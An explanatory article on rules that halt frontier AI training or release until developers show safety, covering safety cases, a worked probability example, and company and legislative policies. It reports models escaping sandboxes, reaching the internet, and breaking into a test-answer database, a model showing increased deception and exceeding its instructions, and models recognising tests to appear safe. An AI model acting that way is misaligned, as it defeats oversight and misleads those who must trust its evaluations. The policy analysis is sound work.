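# Rules that halt frontier AI development unless its developers show that it is safe

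## What these rules would stop, and where the idea came from

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the models of 2026 write software and carry out long research tasks with little supervision. Under a default-halt rule, a developer may not begin or continue a defined step in building a more capable model until a reviewer accepts the developer's case that the step is safe enough. Without such a rule, development usually continues until someone finds evidence of danger.

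Nuclear power and aviation have worked under similar rules for decades. In AI, the idea took shape in proposals from 2023 and 2024 but was largely not put into practice until the second half of 2026. After a series of security incidents, OpenAI then began writing safety cases before some of its own training runs. The practical effect of a halt depends on when it comes in a model's development.

### What a halt means at each stage

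Building a model starts with pretraining. The developer runs a large neural network over a vast amount of text and other data, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of the data. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, abbreviated FLOP. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a frontier model of its time with a trillion parameters and 10^26 FLOP of pretraining. A halt at this stage can mean that the run does not start, or that engineers stop it partway and save the parameters so they can resume later. Anthropic chose the first kind of halt on 30 November 2026. Business Standard reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and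 that no security incident had prompted the decision.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the recent gain in capability comes from this stage. Unlike in pretraining, the model acts inside a computing environment, often with tools, so a run can do damage while it is still going on. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, smaller training runs continued in the meantime so that the company could see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards held.

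That exception reflects a difficulty with testing, which carries risks of its own but also supplies much of the evidence that a safety case needs. Developers test models both during and after training, partly to find out whether a model could, for example, break into well-defended computer systems, and they often run these tests with the model's usual refusals switched off. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A company can do that for a week or two while it repairs its defences. But a standing rule that stopped testing along with training would leave developers with few ways to show that their models are safe, so a workable rule has to allow contained tests.

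Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff put the model to practical use. The model may then have access to the internet, company messages and the code used to build the next model. A halt can cover all such use or only the most sensitive kind. Anthropic's November announcement included a narrow halt. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though staff may use it for other things.

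Release is the step that the public sees, and government oversight has tended to attach itself there. Under an American executive order of June 2026, companies may volunteer to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described. Stopping a release does not stop the work behind it. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, after tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed the scope of its instructions. The company still hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoted at length. (Where a developer publishes the parameters themselves for anyone to download,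 there is nothing left to halt afterwards.)

Developers keep training a model after its release, and the software around it improves. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues covers only about a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus extra training that uses roughly a tenth of the computation that went into pretraining. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case. A halt at this stage would leave the existing product on sale and forbid only the next round of training.

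### Safety cases, reviewers and gates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, meaning that it can stand up to challenge. The author has to explain why the results show acceptable safety, so good test results or a checklist of best practices alone do not qualify. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

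In the United States, the designers of a new nuclear reactor must show that damage to its core would occur less than once in 10,000 years, a figure cited in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). They might list every way they can think of for the core to lose its cooling, estimate how often each would happen, describe the backup pumps that would prevent damage, and add up the remaining risk. They would support the estimates with test records and the operating history of similar plants. If the total is once in 3,000 years, or if the regulator finds a fault that the designers left out, the regulator rejects their case and sends the design back.

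In this example the reviewer, meaning whoever decides whether to accept the case, is the regulator. For AI it might also be the company's own leadership, an outside auditor or a standards body. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else examines it, and decision-makers then receive it, although in some industries a regulator both examines the case and makes the decision.

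A gate is a point in development that a developer may pass only with an accepted safety case. The clearest example in AI so far comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the reviewers are senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Before the case reaches them, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report.

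This is a single gate, and the company judges itself. According to the Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI conceded that its documents do not yet meet the standard of aviation or nuclear power, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### From industrial accidents to AI policy

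Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by showing that they had followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to think through how their own systems might fail. Safety cases grew out of this criticism and made such thinking central. The method later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

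Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that little empirical evidence exists either way, because serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure whether safety cases prevent them. Some engineers have criticised safety cases for creating a false sense of assurance, because it is hard to write a good case or spot a bad one. The same uncertainty applies to using them for AI.

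The borrowing began in earnest around the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. In the weeks before it, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, criticized the "responsible scaling policies" that AI companies had started to adopt for themselves. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger precautions when it finds them. Miotti and Wasil objected that this approach "presumes that Frontier AI is safe until proven otherwise" and lets each company decide how much risk is worth taking.

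Their alternative sorted AI development by computing power. Below a "danger threshold", for which they gave no number, developers could work as before. Above it, a project would be forbidden unless its developer showed a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. They called this "gating critical experiments". Above a second threshold, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP, only a single international institution, which they named MAGIC, could build models. Only the middle band is a default-halt rule in the sense used here, since the top band is a prohibition with one exemption. The frontier model that Buhl and colleagues sketched a year later used a hundred times as much computation as the second threshold, so the proposal would have reserved it for MAGIC.

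Miotti and Wasil listed things a developer might demonstrate, for instance that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking through its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But they acknowledged that AI experts did not know how to show affirmative safety. Taken literally, the middle band would have stopped everyone in 2023 until someone worked out how to show that a model was safe.

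In 2024, Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and three other co-authors used the phrase "affirmative safety", which already appears in the 2023 proposal, to name a general approach to regulation. This approach relies less on computing power than the 2023 proposal did. Regulators would list the kinds of harm that concern them and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that both their development and their deployment practices stayed below it. The paper's example limits range from 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of control. The paper also groups the evidence a developer might present by whether it comes from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training.

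A nuclear analogy can easily go wrong. The 2023 paper describes an American limit of 0.1% as a ceiling on the chance that a reactor raises cancer risk nearby. The 2024 paper uses a 0.1% figure for reactor accidents, but a footnote explains that this means 0.1% of certain other risks the public already faces, which is a comparison with a known background rate. No such rate exists for AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control, so the ceilings in the 2024 paper have to rest on judgement.

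### Why attention moved from release to training

By late 2024, governments and some developers were interested in safety cases, but mostly as a check before release. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example and mentioned only in passing that a safety case might also inform a decision to start a training run. The focus on release made sense as long as the main worry was what customers would do with a model.

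In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database holding the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. A day earlier it had reported that an unreleased model had got onto the internet and published results it had been told to keep private. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, which led to the 11-day stop. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California later sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control.

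Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would have prevented none of the July episodes, because OpenAI had not offered the models to the public in the form that caused the trouble. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. The article also gives a second reason to check models before release, which is that they now help to build their successors. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, and OpenAI said that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A flawed model doing this work could bias experiments or bury inconvenient results without doing anything dramatic.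 Transformer offers this as a possibility and does not document a case, but if it happened, the next model would already be damaged before anyone considered releasing it.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that earlier company frameworks had been useful but had focused mainly on the deployment of completed models, NDTV Profit reported. He said OpenAI now wrote safety cases before frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expected to raise capability significantly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though, and found that all of them set conditions for halting development as well as deployment, and that they typically called for tests during training.

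OpenAI's own rules show why Altman's description is still fair in practice. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its safety policy, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards before deployment, but only a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. By then, the requirement for safeguards during development had existed for more than a year without applying to any model, and both July disclosures came during that time.

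The companies have since extended their checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed shared industry standards under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds of capability, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is close to the middle band of the 2023 proposal, but the thresholds are based on capability instead of computing power, and for now there is no regulator. In September Altman had said, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." Business Standard pointed out that the industry still has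 no common method for deciding whether a model is safe enough to help train its successor.

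## Stopping when danger is shown and stopping unless safety is shown

Without a common method for deciding whether a model is safe enough, developers and regulators will often be unable to tell from the evidence. In those cases, a default-halt rule keeps development halted. The usual alternative, a danger trigger, lets development continue until specified evidence of danger appears.

### Three states of evidence

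Evidence about the next step in a model's development can show danger, show safety, or be inconclusive. It shows danger when it meets the rule's condition for stopping, for example if the model breaks into a protected computer during a test. It shows safety when the reviewer accepts that the remaining risk is below the level the rule allows.

| Evidence | Danger trigger | Default-halt rule |
|---|---|---|
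| Shows danger | Stop | Stop |
| Shows safety | Go | Go |
| Inconclusive | Go | Stop |

The choice of rule therefore matters in proportion to how often the evidence is inconclusive. If reviewers could settle nearly every case, developers would build much the same models under either rule.

A model is in the inconclusive state if nobody has tested it, if its test results conflict, or if it has a possible danger that nobody yet knows how to test for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single project to build human-level AI, covers this last case explicitly. Technical teams would have to make a robust safety case to the project's board at each specified checkpoint. They would stop if the system was not safe enough or if "it is not yet possible to make an affirmative case" with current knowledge.

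OpenAI's August 2026 hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run worked in a similar way. A security incident prompted the hold, but the company made lifting it depend on positive evidence, so two weeks without another incident would not have been enough. OpenAI said it wanted to establish more evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that the model pursues the aims its developers intend.

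In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. On the question of whether to build AI at all, this is a promise to stop when danger is shown, because a company that is merely unsure would carry on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gives no reason to think he would find out if he were wrong.

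The two rules differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, is a separate matter. But a demanding standard for showing either safety or danger leaves more cases inconclusive, so the burden of proof decides more of them.

The inconclusive state disappears once someone has estimated a model's risk and compared it with a single limit. Both rules then stop development above the limit and allow it below. Until someone produces that estimate, a danger trigger lets the developer continue, but a default-halt rule does not.

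### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and real ones would be much harder to estimate. Suppose that 5% of models at some stage of development are unsafe. A test catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The default-halt rule lets work continue only if the chance that a model is unsafe is below 1%. The danger trigger stops work once a model is more likely than not to be unsafe.

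Among 10,000 such models, 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe. The test misses 100 of the unsafe models and correctly clears 8,550 of the safe ones. Of the 8,650 models with a clean result, 100 are therefore unsafe, so a model with a clean result has about a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. That chance is far too low to count as evidence of danger, so work continues under the danger trigger. But it is slightly above the ceiling, so the default-halt rule stops the work.

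The test flags 400 unsafe models and 950 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being unsafe. Most flags are false alarms because safe models are so much more common. If work stops only when a model is more likely than not to be unsafe, it continues on the flagged models too. After this one test, the two rules still disagree about all 10,000 models.

Suppose that developers run a second test with the same accuracy, and that its errors are independent of the first test's errors, meaning that an unsafe model that passed the first test is as likely to pass the second as any other unsafe model. Of the 100 unsafe models that passed the first test, 20 also pass the second, as do 7,695 of the safe ones. The chance that a model with two clean results is unsafe is 20 in 7,715, or about 0.26%, so the rule lets development proceed.

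| Results of the two tests | Unsafe models | Safe models | Chance of being unsafe | Danger trigger | Default-halt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 20 | 7,695 | 0.26% | Go | Go |
| One clean, one flag | 160 | 1,710 | 8.6% | Go | Stop |
| Both flags | 320 | 95 | 77% | Stop | Stop |

The rules now give different results for 1,870 models instead of 10,000. These are 160 unsafe models and 1,710 safe ones that the default-halt rule stops and the danger trigger would have let through. In total, the default-halt rule stops the 19% of safe models that fail at least one test.

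A safe model with one flag and one clean result need not be held back forever. Two more clean results would bring the estimate down to about 0.46%, and the gate would open. This works only if the developer reports every result, including the flag. A developer who could rerun the tests and report only the clean results would eventually get most unsafe models through as well.

A government could also make the danger trigger more sensitive, so that any single flag stops the work. After two tests, that rule and the default-halt rule would stop the same 2,285 models. But the danger trigger still does not require anyone to run the tests. If the developer skips the second test, or both, no flag appears and work continues, whereas under the default-halt rule the work stays halted.

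The result also depends on the starting figure of 5%. A reviewer who started from 4% would get 0.92% after one clean test and would let development go ahead without asking for another. The starting figure doesn't come from the test, so a developer and a reviewer can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to go ahead. A safety case therefore has to defend its starting assumptions as well as its tests.

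The ceiling on risk matters even more. If the chance that a model is unsafe had to be below 1 in 100,000, the example limit that Wasil and colleagues gave for loss of control, the model would need six independent clean results instead of two, and 47% of safe models would fail at least one of the six and be stopped. Developers could lower that percentage by using a test that raises fewer false alarms.

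### When the tests share a blind spot

The second test was so informative because its errors were independent of the first test's. Suppose instead that whatever gets an unsafe model past the first test also gets it past the second. Then all 100 unsafe models that passed the first test also pass the second, along with the same 7,695 safe ones. The chance that a model passing both tests is unsafe is 100 in 7,795, or about 1.3%.

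The model is now slightly more likely to be unsafe than it was after one clean test. The unsafe models that passed the first test are certain to pass the second, while a safe model still has a 10% chance of a false alarm, so another clean result is very weak evidence that the model is unsafe. The gate should stay shut. But a reviewer who assumes that the tests are independent will calculate a 0.26% chance that the model is unsafe and open the gate. That decision would be right only if the second test caught at least 23 of the 100 unsafe models that the first one missed, and the reviewer can't tell from the two clean results whether it would.

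A likely source of such a blind spot is an AI model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems could already sometimes recognise when they were in a test environment, and that experts expected more powerful systems to be better at it. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten tests that it recognises might provide little more evidence of safety than one. A safety case that combined their success rates as if the tests were independent would be badly wrong.

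A different kind of evidence would help more than further tests of the same kind. Wasil and colleagues imagine two models that give identical answers in a set of situations. Developers have trained one to follow instructions, while the other has unintentionally learned to ignore them when it infers that nobody is paying attention. A tool that examines the models' internal workings passes the check if it can distinguish the two using only those situations. Such a tool could also have blind spots, but probably different ones. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from detailed study of models' internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

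### Which step the gate covers, and who opens it

A policy can be strict about one step of development and lax about the next. A law could apply a default-halt rule to release and a danger trigger to training. The example model with a 1.2% chance of being unsafe would then stay off the market, but its developer could keep using it to write code for its successor. OpenAI's gate for reinforcement learning runs and its later reviews between stages of development are both default-halt rules, but a model can breach one when the other doesn't apply to it.

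The step also determines what the safety case has to show. According to OpenAI's November account, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the company depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Evidence that a computing cluster has no route to the internet is a strong reason to let a training run continue but almost no reason to release the model to the public.

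These rules also differ in who decides. OpenAI's own executives run its default-halt rule for training. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Stanciuc (2026) described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent before it could block a model. OpenAI's rule has a stricter default than the bill's danger trigger but a less independent judge, and neither a strict default nor an independent judge makes up for the lack of the other.

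In the worked example, the reviewer has to choose the starting estimate and judge whether the tests share a blind spot, so two reviewers could put the model in different states from the same results. Mowshowitz raised this problem about the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require, asking who would decide whether a report was good enough.

A proposal can specify which step needs review and who reviews it, but leave unclear what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei called for outside audits that could block the deployment of unsafe systems. This does not specify what happens when the auditors cannot tell whether a system is unsafe. He also called for a law that would prevent companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards.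 Here the word "unless" makes stopping the default, so a company that cannot show that it meets the standards may not proceed.

### What silence from the reviewer means

A reviewer may not answer, perhaps because it has too few staff or is waiting for documents. Under a plain default-halt rule, silence counts as a refusal, and the developer must wait. A legislature could instead set a deadline after which the developer may go ahead unless the reviewer has objected.

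A rule that halts development unless safety is shown can have a very different effect depending on whether a regulator's silence at the deadline counts as refusal or approval. Suppose that a regulator receives 20 safety cases in a year and has enough staff to examine 12 of them before their deadlines. If silence is a refusal, the other eight developers wait. If silence is approval, their eight models go ahead even though nobody has read the safety cases. For those eight, the rule then stops development only if danger is shown, after a waiting period in which nobody has looked for danger.

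Anthropic's 14-day hold on using a new frontier model to improve its successors has no outside reviewer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow over time. The hold is useful because it gives people time to study the model and perhaps find a problem, but when it ends, the model can start work without anyone having shown that it is safe.

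Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay, adds that a qualified agency could extend it. If the agency could do so because the evidence had not satisfied it, the rule would become a default-halt rule whenever the agency was willing to use that power. If the agency had to find a danger first, the rule would remain a danger trigger with a delay. In either case, the model would be deployed at the end of the period if the agency did not act.

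Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run was due to end in January, but Freedom Bunker reported that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Under that condition, the run cannot begin until someone decides that the company is ready, even if the date has passed.

If an agency's silence counts as refusal, the agency could stop a company indefinitely without giving a reason. A law could keep that default but limit the delay, for example by letting the developer ask a court to order a decision by a certain date. The court would require the agency to decide, but would not treat its silence as approval.

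Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc. An evaluator who had found no such risk, or had not finished looking, would send no report, and the developer would carry on.

### Rules that switch from "go" to "halt"

Many policies combine the two defaults. They let development continue freely until a model reaches a certain level of capability, then require the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it reviewed in December 2025, and conditions for halting development in eight.

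A capability test can show that a model is able to do serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, without showing that it will. Once a test has shown this ability, the model is above the threshold, and development halts by default unless the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. Below the threshold, development can continue until a test shows that the model has this ability.

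The default switches from "go" to "stop" at the threshold only if the policy requires a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found that most lacked clear, binding commitments to stop development if safeguards fell short. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". This wording also allows xAI to continue, so the default remains "go" even after the threshold.

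At the other extreme, a hybrid rule can require evidence that nobody knows how to produce. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company conceded that compliance might require research breakthroughs, because it would have to provide affirmative evidence of a model's safety, which was "generally not possible today". The company took this to mean that it would pause if capabilities outran its ability to produce the evidence. Development would have been unrestricted up to the threshold and then blocked for an unknown length of time.

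The evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold can also be inconclusive. Suppose the capability test misses one in five of the models above the threshold. Those models stay under the "go" default, however strict the gate is. If everyone assumes that a model is below the threshold until a test proves otherwise, the hybrid is a danger trigger at the point where it matters most.

A developer can avoid this by treating a model that may have crossed the threshold as if it had. OpenAI did so with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company extended its strictest monitoring requirements to all use of the model with tools after deciding on 7 August 2026 that it might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Those requirements applied for three and a half weeks before OpenAI formally placed Astra at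 that level.

Another way is to choose a threshold that is easier to measure than dangerous capability. The 2023 proposal used computing power, and a developer knows roughly how much of it a run will use before the run starts. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November 2026 proposal for shared industry standards, suggests perplexity instead, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but it mostly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone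 would miss some of the gains that matter most.

The November proposal also sets a series of thresholds rather than a single one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on what monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Between thresholds a developer could proceed without making a new safety case, so the spacing matters as much as the requirements. If the thresholds were far apart, a company could pass one on evidence from a weaker model and then make most of its progress before reaching the next.

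The same switch can also happen within minutes. OpenAI's monitoring system tracks models during training and testing and sends an alert when it detects signs of problems such as data theft. According to Help Net Security, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Work continues by default until an alert arrives, when the burden of proof moves to whoever wants to continue.

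In the worked example with a single test, this rule would stop the 1,350 flagged models, most of them safe, until someone cleared each one. It would catch 400 of the 500 unsafe models and leave 8,650 models alone, whereas a default-halt rule would stop all 10,000. The other 100 unsafe models would set off no alert, so nobody would have to provide evidence about their safety.

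## Which existing and proposed rules halt by default

Suppose that a company has just trained its most capable model, and its tests neither show nor rule out that the model could break into a hospital's computers on its own. Whether staff may start using the model the next morning depends on the rules that bind the company. Those rules differ in which step they gate, who has to show what, who decides, and what the company may do if nobody decides anything.

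As of December 2026, nearly all the halting rules in force for American developers are ones the companies wrote or agreed to themselves, and the companies also judge whether they have met them. Rules that would make developers wait for outside approval exist only as bills, proposals and a request to a Florida judge.

### Company policies

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a default halt. The company defined capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and attached stricter safeguards to each. From late 2024, staff assessing a model near a threshold had to make the case that it was still below it. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. If the company then could not put the stricter safeguards in place, it promised to pause training models at least as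 capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, made the decisions.

Anthropic applied part of this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards without establishing that the model needed them. It could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The inconclusive evidence therefore led to extra security and filtering, but not a halt.

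Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for improving its safeguards, and Risk Reports on its models. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company's lead has no bearing on whether its model is safe, so two models with identical test results could now be treated differently. Anthropic may also rarely have such a lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

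In November Anthropic went further than its written policy requires. Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, according to Freedom Bunker, and the company has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The hold on releases works as a default halt because it lasts until detection improves, even if no misuse occurs in the meantime. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. Anthropic can drop them without breaking any rule.

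OpenAI's written rules have become stricter over the same period, with the September guidelines that gate its frontier reinforcement learning runs. That month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). His statement covers all training, including pretraining, whereas the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

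The standards that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November would apply the same default to the whole industry at successive capability thresholds. But Altman and Brockman did not put a number on any threshold or name anyone to enforce the standards. Nobody could say whether the model in the hospital example had reached a threshold, and its developer would be free to decide that it had not.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company makes a model that reaches one of these levels generally available only after an internal governance body has found its safety case adequate. For the levels that concern AI research itself, this review also covers large-scale internal use. The framework requires no such review before training, and work below the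 levels continues by default. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If any of them had reached a critical level, the governance body must have accepted a safety case within that time, but the framework does not require anyone outside Google to check its judgment.

### Laws in force

The European Union has come closest to legally requiring a default halt. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign as a way of complying. A signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards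 and reassess the model before proceeding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

This wording makes stopping the default, and it covers development as well as release. But the signatory makes the determination itself, using criteria it wrote. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring the company, for instance, to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities and to leave a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. The Commission's AI Office receives a report on the model around the time it goes on the market but does not approve it in advance. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, but in either case it must first find something wrong. The Code is therefore a default-halt rule for the company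 but a danger trigger for the regulator. In the hospital example, a developer that applied the Code conscientiously would hold the model back, but one that wrote lenient criteria could proceed, and the Commission would have to notice and build a case.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not halt development by default. It requires no official approval for models and gives officials no power to block them. Its fullest requirements apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

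SB 53 legally binds a developer to the default it chooses, so one that promised in its framework to halt and then carried on would be breaking the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real" where necessary. A company can then keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces.

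### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, partly resembles a default-halt rule. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers could not deploy such a model commercially unless they took part in the programme and gave the department any information it requested, which could include the model's parameters. Those who deployed anyway would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

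The bill would block a release if the developer refused to take part in the tests, but it would not require the developer to show that its model is safe. It sets no level of risk that a model must stay below, so a company could submit the hospital model, receive an inconclusive or even alarming result, and then release it. The department would learn a great deal from the tests and would have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which might then pass a second law requiring developers to show safety before release.

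The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much more restrictive. Reports give two dates for it because the sponsors announced it twice. On 3 September 2026, Sanders's office described the bill as "forthcoming" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reported the announcement as an introduction. The sponsors unveiled the legislation itself on 23 September (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026; Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

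The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also changed their definition of superintelligence between documents. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release introducing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to outperform humans across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. A model that equals professionals at programming, mathematics and legal research but is worse than humans at most other things could meet the summary's definition but not the release's.

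The bill joins three rules that work differently. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, and a developer could not lift it with any evidence of safety, so it is a prohibition and not a default-halt rule. The pause covers all "advanced AI development" and lasts until a new federal body is running and has set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Here too the developer has no burden it could discharge. An excellent safety case delivered on the first day would not shorten the pause by an hour, because only the government can meet the condition. (Whether it could ever end in practice is a separate question.)

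After the pause, advanced systems would need federal permission before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times. This requirement is the bill's true default-halt rule. In the sponsors' summary, the agency would review models to ensure safe "development and deployment", which suggests that the requirement might also cover training. Neither source gives the standard developers would have to meet, which the new agency would presumably set.

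Companies that evade the pause or the ban could face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

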